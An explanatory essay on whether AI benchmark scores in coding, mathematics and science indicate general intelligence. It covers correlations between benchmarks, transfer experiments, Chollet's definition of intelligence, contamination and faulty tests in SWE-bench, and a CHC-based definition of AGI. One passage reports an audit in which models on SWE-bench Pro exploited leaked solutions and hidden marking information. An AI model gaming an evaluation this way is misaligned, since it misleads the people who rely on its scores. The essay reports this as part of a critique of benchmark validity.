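They also gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a multiple-choice test in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated at only 0.09. Psychologists use these puzzles, called Raven's matrices, as a standard measure of abstract reasoning in people. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests the general factor could be weaker in a battery with more tests of this kind.

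### Correlations within and between subjects

If coding, mathematics and science were mostly separate abilities, two coding tests would correlate much more strongly than a coding test and a mathematics test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports that, across 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Rank correlations depend only on how the models rank on each test, not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

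The small gap is good evidence that a model's ranking in one subject helps predict its ranking in another. But a typical test in one category accounts for only about 46% (0.68 squared) of the variation in ranks on a test in another.

Epoch AI warns that some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and that the spread of release dates inflates the correlations here too. One benchmark in its collection has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Benchmarks that include only recent models are more likely to rank them differently.

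Epoch AI's principal component analysis used a wider range of tests, including computer games, video questions and simulated office work. This variety is probably one reason why the first component explained only about half the variance. All the tests had positive and fairly similar weights in it, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. Many models had no score on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. This may have made the results look more orderly than they were.

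A second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored highly on it if, relative to their general level, they were better at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

Claudiness is a small effect, but it matters for AGI test batteries because it separates coding from mathematics, two domains they usually include. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models improved at that work without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

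### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of that work, and the scores still rise together. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but it treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one.

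If the deep explanation is right, a model that excels at coding, mathematics and science should also do fairly well at a subject outside the battery that its developers neglected. There is much less reason to expect this if the contingent explanation is right.

Model size may be a shared cause. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's score on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Scores rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that. Size could also explain some of the correlation that remained after Krakauer removed the time trend, because a company may release a large model and a small one in the same month. But a larger model may just have room for more separate skills, so this finding is consistent with either a general ability or a collection of separate ones.

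Krakauer suggests that training data could also create correlations without any shared way of reasoning, because language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. But if every model had the same data, the data couldn't explain why some models do better than others. The explanation works only if some models have learned from more good text than others, and if that text includes more good material in all three of mathematics, code and science. That seems likely for large web crawls, but less so for the specialised problems that developers now buy or create for each subject.

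Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that a positive manifold can arise without a general ability. He proposed that each test draws on a sample from a large pool of small skills, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 independent skills of equal importance and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, and their scores will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. In a battery of three such tests, the first principal component would explain 73% of the variance, even though no general ability underlies the scores.

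Thomson's theory fits language models quite well. A coding problem and a physics problem both require a model to read a question closely, do some arithmetic, keep track of intermediate results and give the answer in the right form. A model that is bad at any of these will lose marks in every subject. Under this theory, a high score across the battery would still be good evidence of ability on other tasks that use the same skills, but a poor guide to tasks that use different ones.

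The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. All these studies compare language models, most of which were meant to be useful for many purposes. The correlations would have been much lower if the samples had included specialised systems such as AlphaGo, a calculator and a protein-folding program. An evaluator needs to know how often a specialised system would pass all three tests before treating three passes as evidence of generality, and these samples provide little evidence about that.

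### Training a model in one domain

Correlations between models can't show whether improving one ability would improve the others. Countries with more cars also tend to have more dishwashers because both increase with wealth, but giving a family a dishwasher doesn't get them a car. Training a model in one subject and then testing it in the others is a more direct approach.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They usually used several thousand problems from each source. The puzzles included "knights and knaves", in which the solver works out who is lying. They trained the copies with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more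 likely. Their tests included competition mathematics, HumanEval and puzzles, but nothing on science.

The table gives the average scores, in per cent, of copies that started from the base model, the version without extra training in following instructions.

| Further training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
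| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |

Each kind of training worked best in its own domain. Training on puzzles also raised the mathematics average by seven points, and training on mathematics more than doubled the puzzle score. But training on mathematics lowered the code average by three points, and training on code lowered the mathematics average by about as much.

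Some of these changes may have more to do with the form of the answers than with reasoning. The base model scored only 0.3% on the Zebra puzzles, and training on either mathematics or code raised this to around 20% or 30%. The instruction-trained version of the same model already scored 31.5%, gained almost nothing from training on code, and got worse after training on mathematics. The base model probably wasn't answering in a form that the marking program could read, and any practice at answering questions fixed this.

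The form of an answer can also make transfer look worse than it is. Li and colleagues read the answers of the base model that had practised only code and found rigid habits that often prevented the marking program from finding its answers to other kinds of question. When they changed the wording around the questions for an instruction-trained model that had practised knights and knaves puzzles, its score on 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 73.2% to 1.8%. The problems were the same, so the model had probably not lost its mathematical ability.

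Results for the instruction-trained model are therefore more informative, because it had already learned to present an answer. Practice at knights-and-knaves puzzles raised its score on the 500 mathematics problems from 69.0% to 73.2%, and it solved seven of 30 problems from a harder competition, up from four. Practice at code raised the same 69.0% score to 72.0%. But all three versions of the mathematics training lowered its code average, by two to seven points.

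Two sets of training problems in the same subject can have different effects on coding scores. Training the base model on varied mathematics problems raised its HumanEval score from 70% to 82% but lowered its score on MBPP, another coding test, from 65% to 39%. Training it only on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, lowered its HumanEval score to 24%. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding need different kinds of reasoning. That would not explain why one coding score rose while the other fell, so narrow training and the form of the answers are probably at least as important.

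The effects of combining subjects are also hard to predict. Training on mathematics or puzzles alone changed the code average by a few points, but training on both together lowered it by more than 22. Adding code to the mixture prevented this drop. Training on all three subjects gave the best overall average, 56.6%, though the puzzle score was lower than after training on puzzles alone.

### Transfer to and from science

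Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, studied six domains, namely science, mathematics, code, logic, tables and simulation. Most of the simulation tasks involve predicting what a piece of code will do. They first trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-3B, on 1,000 problems from one domain at a time.

Transfer between domains was very uneven. Training on tables improved accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics improved it by only 5.0. Training on all six domains together worked better in every domain than training on any single one, although the mixture also contained more problems.

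Yang and colleagues then looked at how each domain changes a model's parameters. A training step moves the parameters in a particular direction, called the gradient. If the gradients from two domains point in similar directions, a small step that improves the model in one should also improve it in the other. If they point in opposite directions, a step that helps one will harm the other. In symbols, a step of size η along the gradient *g*ₐ from domain A changes the error in domain B by approximately

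−η(*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ).

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so the error falls. It is zero when they are at right angles, so the step makes almost no difference to domain B.

Mathematics and code had the weakest connections to the other domains, and their connection to each other was the weakest of all. Some of the gradients pointed in slightly opposite directions. Tables had the strongest connections, including to science and logic. Early in training, the model learned science faster than any other subject, but what it learned was only moderately useful elsewhere.

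This is surprising, because mathematics and coding scores correlate strongly across models. Yang and colleagues think it happened because the models had already seen a lot of mathematics and code before the experiment. On this view, any general benefit came earlier, and further practice only refines skills specific to each subject. That is plausible, but they did not test it by starting from a model that had seen little of either.

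They used the gradients to design a curriculum that favours domains with broad benefits and those the model is learning quickly. Compared with choosing domains at random, the curriculum raised the average over 14 tests from 31.8% to 33.9% for the Qwen model and from 29.2% to 31.3% for the Llama model. It included less mathematics and code than random choice would have, yet scores in both subjects mostly held steady or rose. Llama's score on the MATH problems rose from 41.9% to 46.9%. Practice in other subjects can apparently make up for less practice in mathematics, at least in a model this weak.

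The science results are harder to interpret because the scores were low. With the new curriculum, the Qwen model got 31.9% on GPQA Diamond, about what it would get by knowing 9% of the answers and guessing the rest. Differences of one or two points at this level are very weak evidence of how scientific ability transfers in a model that scores 96%.

### Does the method of training matter?

In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of teaching mathematics to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters: reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They then tested five skills separately in mathematics, physics and other subjects: calculating, listing all the possible cases, following a process step by step, recalling facts, and finding errors.

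The models trained by reinforcement learning kept a fairly even balance of skills, including on physics problems. Those trained by imitation improved sharply at one or two skills, often calculation or finding errors, but fell below their starting level at others. Both methods changed a similar proportion of the models' parameters, so the amount of change doesn't explain the difference. Neither method much improved performance on tasks that involve little reasoning, such as writing an article.

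Two models with the same mathematics score might therefore differ in physics if one learned by reinforcement and the other by imitation. Correlations across hundreds of models average over such differences, and companies rarely publish enough about how they train their models for an evaluator to correct for these differences.

The models in these experiments were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Some of the open models that Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 already had 180 billion or more. Larger models may transfer skills between subjects better, or they may have been trained so much in every subject that more training in one adds little to their ability in the others.

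The experiments also changed only the last stage of training. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. A general ability could form during pretraining without showing up as transfer later. Ivanov and colleagues cite a finding that code in the training data improved reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that coding may transfer more widely when a model learns it early. A direct test would pretrain several large models on different amounts of mathematics, code and science and compare their scores in all three, but it would be very expensive.

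## Do high scores show generality or skill at particular benchmarks?

Scores in coding, mathematics and science could rise together because models have a general ability, or because developers train them heavily on all three. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that scores on familiar kinds of task can't show which explanation is right.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

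*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses chess to explain why people mistake a machine's skill at one task for general ability. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and could probably learn many other things. In the 1970s, researchers expected that a champion chess program would also need general abilities such as planning and learning. But a machine can reach the same skill without being good at learning. Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of moves, and neither the program nor the method was much use outside similar board games.

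Chollet describes two ways developers can give a machine skill at a task without giving it general ability. One is to build in knowledge. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ puzzle and writes the method as a program, the program may get full marks, but the engineer did the thinking. The other is to supply more data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play very well, but it would be no better at any other game.

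Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet concludes that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, not skill itself. To measure it, an evaluator would need to know the system's final level of skill, its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the test. Priors are what the system already knows about a task before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the solution needed for the test differs from one that was enough during practice. It is zero if the simplest program that handles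 every practice example also handles the test.

Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence, and the total is an average over many tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 1.8. The ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the quick learner and 0.5/2.0 = 0.25 for the slow one. A benchmark would give them the same score, but the first is four times as intelligent on this measure.

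Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real language model, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that would do a job, which no algorithm can find in general. He offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, not as the only correct definition. The main practical lesson is that a task has to be new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers can otherwise build their own preparation for the task into the system. Chollet designed ARC, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with this in mind.

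Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has worked on AGI for decades, similarly defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system under these conditions has finite computing power, must often act before it has finished thinking, and meets tasks for which nobody prepared it. Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and describes an AGI as an artificial scientist. Wang and Bennett make these limits part of the definition of intelligence, while Chollet's formula counts information but not computing time or energy, which he mentions only as possible additions.

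In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker questions Chollet's definition, accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet's formula also gives a low score to a system that could already do every task before the test, because it would have nothing left to learn. Such a system would still be an AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition, which concerns only what a system can do. Chollet accepts that a test of skill is the right test when the skill is all one wants. His argument applies when someone uses success on the tested tasks to predict success on others, as people who treat a battery as evidence of AGI usually do.

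*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) claims that correct answers on benchmarks have no value for inferring general intelligence, because something else could have caused them. This is too strong, because we can try to rule out the other causes, as doctors do when they infer a disease from symptoms that have several possible causes. For benchmarks, the main alternatives are that the model has seen the problems before, that it has learned patterns specific to a particular test, or that the test measures something other than what its name suggests.

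### Has the model seen the problems before?

A high score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, may partly reflect memorization. Researchers can test this by writing new problems of the same kind and checking whether the score falls.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 such problems without help from AI. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private. A harder set would have lowered scores even without contamination, so they checked that the two sets matched. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

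Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

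Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data only for its largest model. They suspect that stronger models had learned to do school arithmetic, whether or not they had also seen the answers.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) were much more pessimistic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same, so a model that understood the original should have done equally well on the new versions. Most of the 25 models did worse, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a separate experiment, scores fell by up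 to 65% when the problems included a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as five kiwis being smaller than average in a problem about counting kiwis.

The evidence from changing the names and numbers in problems is weaker than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models and accounted for the fact that fifty versions of one problem are not independent. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the original study claimed to have matched them, and this explained half of the eight changes. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats tested.

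Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that added irrelevant details, so their criticism does not apply to its result. That result shows a weakness in the models of 2024, but the weakness is poor reading rather than reliance on memorised answers.

Both studies used models that are now old. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) includes a newer one, Qwen3-4B, with about four billion parameters. After ordinary training on worked solutions, it scored 70.5% on GSM-Symbolic, and training focused on how a problem's quantities are related raised this to 78.4%. Both versions still did better on the original GSM8K. This suggests that small models remain sensitive to changes in a problem, but it provides little evidence about the largest models. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the 2024 study, the drop was already negligible.

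### Remembered repairs

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software repairs, provides more evidence of contamination in recent models. The projects are public, so the faults and the programmers' original repairs are online. In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, recited details of the description and the repair, including line numbers.

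This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect by removing tasks it identifies as contaminated. The scores of the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8%, which would reduce a score of 75% to about 66%. The fall was under 10% for repairs that take a programmer less than an hour and over 20% for those that take one to four hours. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder set with entries from older models, scores fell by up to 55.9%.

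*BenchChecker* interprets this pattern as a sign that models rely more on memory when a repair is difficult. That would be worrying, because people who claim that AGI is near tend to cite success on the hardest tasks. But the contaminated tasks may also have been easier than others in the same time band. If so, removing them would lower scores even for a model that had memorised nothing.

Earlier defences of the benchmark relied on indirect evidence. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) repeats the original SWE-bench paper's observation that a task's difficulty did not depend on when programmers had resolved it. If models were relying on memory, they should have done better on older tasks, which had been online longer. That was reasonable evidence about the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence about newer models, which could have seen every task in the set.

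### Learning the habits of a test

A developer can also raise a model's score without showing it any of the test problems. Training on similar problems teaches the model which kinds of answer score well. AI researcher Andrew Ng points out in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that teams end up tuning their models to published tests at least indirectly. Even a team that never trains on a test may try many methods and keep those that score best on it. Bean and colleagues compare this to contamination, since information about the test still reaches the model through the developers' choices.

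Zhang and colleagues found signs of such tuning when they tested lesser-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard. Many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so their developers had apparently improved the models' GSM8K scores more than their skill at arithmetic.

SWE-bench Verified also rewarded familiarity because many of its tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. In 82 of them (59.4%), serious faults in the tests or the description made the task extremely difficult or impossible.

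The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required an unnecessary detail. One task asked for a change to make a diagram-drawing program read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a model could make the change correctly and still fail because it had given its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three.

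Faults like these lower the score of a good programmer who is new to the project more than the score of a model that has memorized details of it. In one task, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 could add it because it recalled in its reasoning that the setting had probably arrived around version 4.1 of the software.

The later scores are hard to explain without some familiarity of this kind. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved the rest would score 83.6%. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the best score on the testing site vals.ai had reached 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 tasks, by September 2026. Unless someone had fixed the tests, that model solved at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized the original repairs or guessed the hidden requirements from the usual style of the projects, and neither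 would help much with a company's private software.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites other evidence that models know these projects. Models correctly identified the path of the relevant file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. The second figure shows that much of this is general skill at guessing how programmers organise their files, so the gap between the two figures is a better estimate of the advantage of familiarity. The paper also reports an earlier finding that about a third of successful repairs were for tasks whose description or comments already contained the solution.

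In response, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation on three versions of SWE-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the suspicious tasks from its headline figures. Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still runs 484 of the tasks. Vals.ai archived the test as saturated.

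OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its investigation had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. The first scores were about 23%, against more than 70% for comparable models on the old test. The new tasks were also harder, so memory can't explain the whole gap. Sceptics nevertheless saw the results as proof of their case, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the difference to contamination.

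The steep rise in scores on the new test since then doesn't settle the question either. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an audit in which models working on SWE-bench Pro had found leaked solutions and hidden information about the marking. The models did substantially worse once the auditors removed this material. Finding it takes some skill at using a computer, but not the skill the test is supposed to measure.

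### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A score can mislead even if the model has never seen the problems or practised for the test, because the test may have weak construct validity. For example, several benchmarks supply a standard program and a faster one for each task, to test whether models can write fast code. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that researchers ran the programs for 1,538 such tasks 30 times each. Only 6.11% of the supposedly faster programs were significantly faster than the standard ones on the tests provided, so for most tasks the tests could not detect the difference in speed they were meant to measure.

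Many benchmarks are published without checks for problems like this. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Most defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-life tasks.

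The choice of questions can limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle large ones. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised its scores. They object mainly to treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

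Desai and colleagues looked for this kind of problem in the scores. If "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks measured different abilities, a model's answers on both should be easier to predict from two ability scores than from one. Two scores predicted the answers hardly any better. A battery may therefore cover fewer abilities than its labels suggest, although a single general ability would produce the same result.

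Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A coding test and a science test may rank models similarly partly because both reward a model for giving one exact answer in the required form.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make a more basic criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and another for things that can tickle you, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "general" abilities resemble this museum because they are finite collections whose makers chose the contents partly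 for convenience.

Raji and colleagues' two main cases are ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Researchers treated progress on them as progress towards general vision and language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that if these were tests of general abilities, their makers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of the ability. They think benchmarks work well for practical tasks with clear limits, such as transcribing speech, where success on the test is close to what users want.

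Raji and colleagues explicitly set AGI aside, but the criticism applies at least as well to AGI batteries, because "all cognitive tasks" is a vaguer target than "vision" and test makers chose subjects partly for ease of marking. A finite test can sometimes support a general conclusion. Opinion polls question a thousand people to learn about millions, which works because pollsters know whom they want to represent and how they chose the sample. But nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from. Burnell and colleagues offer a partial substitute by dividing human cognition into ten faculties to test, including attention, memory and social cognition.

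### What the defenders reply

Defenders of testing can answer many of these criticisms by improving the tests, for example by keeping the questions private. Burnell and colleagues recommend this, along with independent checks of the tasks and results. They do not think existing benchmarks are enough, partly because many of the good ones are public. But privacy is hard to maintain, because evaluators usually have to send the questions to a company's computers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k problems to companies this way, so they held back some extra problems in case the others leaked.

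Another remedy is to use problems that didn't exist when developers trained the model. LiveCodeBench Pro took its problems from new programming contests and added a set every quarter, but *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the last public set covered July to September 2025. Evaluators of 2026 models would have to collect problems from later contests. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add new software tasks.

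Evaluators can also check whether a model's answers look memorised. *SWE Atlas* compared the code that models wrote for its tasks with the original programmers' code. The average similarity was 0.16 or less for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, whereas a copy would score close to 1. Even their successful solutions differed from the originals, which is good evidence against word-for-word copying. A model could still have remembered the general idea of a repair and written its own version.

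These remedies work well against contamination but only partly answer Chollet's objection. He points out that new levels of a familiar video game are still the same game, and that a model can practise on as many similar levels as its developers can produce. A new arithmetic problem shows that a model can do arithmetic rather than recite answers, but it doesn't show that the model could learn something unlike arithmetic. Ng's proposed test comes closer to testing that ability. A judge would invent several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, without revealing the job in advance. The AI would pass if it did the work as well as a skilled person.

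Defenders can also say that medical students practise on past papers, and nobody concludes that their results are worthless. The comparison is fair up to a point, because practising on similar problems is a normal way to learn. But a student who passes has learned from a modest number of examples, so the result is also evidence of an ability to learn. A language model may have practised on far more problems than any student could read in a lifetime. Its pass can be equally good evidence that it knows the subject but much weaker evidence that it could learn another.

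Psychologists also worry about practice when they want to measure intelligence rather than knowledge. Chollet notes that they assume people taking an intelligence test have not rehearsed its tasks. Mathematics and programming exams are not based on this assumption, and AGI batteries consist largely of such tests.

### Which problems would a larger battery solve?

Some of these problems become less serious when evaluators combine several tests. If contamination raises the score on one test out of ten by eight points, it raises the average by only 0.8 points. An evaluator can also notice that the score is out of line with the others and replace the test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Faulty answer keys and unusual question formats also tend to affect an average less, provided that the other tests don't share them.

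Tests in a battery often share the same weaknesses. If all the tests are public benchmarks, all of them may be contaminated. If contamination adds eight points to each score, the average also rises by eight points and no score stands out. If every test requires one exact answer, practice at giving exact answers could raise all the scores. Adding a fourth subject in the same format would make the battery look broader but do little to expose these problems. Private questions or human-marked tasks would do more.

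Chollet's criticism applies to a battery however many tests it has. He directed it at collections such as GLUE, whose tasks developers know in advance and can prepare for one by one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly argue that success on benchmarks, even across many tasks, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They add that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them.

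But a larger battery does make it more expensive to get high scores by preparing for each task. A developer facing fifty different kinds of task has to prepare for all fifty, unless some common ability makes part of that work unnecessary. A company with enough money might do it anyway, and the resulting system would be useful. If the fifty tasks covered most of what people do with their minds, the system would come close to AGI in the sense of being able to do the work, although Chollet would still want to know how it handled a new kind of task. A battery limited to coding, mathematics and science leaves many other kinds of mental work untested.

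## What do coding, mathematics and science leave out?

To know what a battery leaves out, an evaluator needs a list of what it should contain. Psychologists have spent more than a century sorting human mental abilities into groups, and two teams of AI researchers have drawn on that work to make such lists. Coding, mathematics and science make up a small part of each.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

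The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines the work of three psychologists to describe how people's mental abilities differ and how those abilities are related. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from accumulated knowledge. His student John Horn added other broad abilities, such as visual processing and short-term memory. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 sets of test results and arranged the abilities he found in three levels.

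The levels come from factor analysis, which researchers also use to look for a general factor in AI models. People who are good at repeating a string of digits are usually good at repeating a string of words, so psychologists treat both as signs of one narrow ability, memory span. Memory span correlates with other kinds of short-term recall, and together these form a broad ability. The broad abilities correlate with each other too, so Carroll put a general ability like Spearman's *g* at the top, though Horn did not believe that *g* existed.

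Kevin McGrew later merged these models into one. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes his version as having 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, reading and writing, processing speed, hearing, smell, touch and movement. Quantitative knowledge, which covers mathematics, is also a broad ability. Knowledge of science is only a narrow one, and programming is not among the 16 broad abilities.

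### Ten domains of ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose CHC to decide which abilities count because they consider it the best-supported model of human intelligence, and because almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow it to some extent. McGrew and Gary Marcus are among the co-authors.

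They adapted CHC's broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, for a maximum score of 100%. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure only mental abilities. The table shows one task from each domain and the points that mathematics and science earn directly.

| Domain | Example of a task | Points for mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 2 |
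| Reading and writing | Find the spelling mistakes in a long document | 0 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about bags of pens | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 |
| Working memory | Say whether two short tunes are the same | 0 |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story read days earlier | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 0 |
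| Visual processing | Notice that an aeroplane in a picture has lost a wing | 0 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 |
| Speed | Say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 0 |

On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These totals come from people's judgments of individual tasks, not from a single automatic benchmark. The framework describes what a system must be able to do, gives sample questions, and often names an existing dataset with a pass mark. For example, a score above 95% on GSM8K earns both points for arithmetic if the model has not memorised the answers and can handle small changes to the questions. To earn the points for not inventing facts, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on a set of factual questions, without searching the web.

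Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders could reach different totals. The descriptions vary in precision, and deciding whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or an essay is clear takes some judgment. The published totals have no margin of error, so a difference of a few points between two models would mean little. The 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is too large for this uncertainty to matter much, since the version of GPT-4 they assessed could not process images or sound at all.

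A perfect score also requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, and many graduates would fall short of it. The system has to do multivariate calculus, transcribe speech over background noise and produce short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone who has mastered every area tested, not just someone with a degree.

Nobody appears to have published totals for newer models. The Hendrycks and colleagues website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes another way to combine the ten scores, uses the same two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its scores from the original paper. The 57% is therefore more than a year old and doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would score.

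### What the three subjects are worth

Full marks in coding, mathematics and science would directly earn 12 of the 100 points. Mathematics is its own domain and is worth 10 points. Science is worth 2 points, as one of the five parts of general knowledge. Coding has no domain of its own, and none of the scored tasks requires writing a program.

The marking rules in Hendrycks and colleagues' appendices support this calculation. A system can show its scientific knowledge through Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school. Top marks in one subject earn one of the two science points and top marks in a second earn the other, so a third subject adds nothing. Mathematics offers two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The problems are no harder than those in school competitions and early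 university courses.

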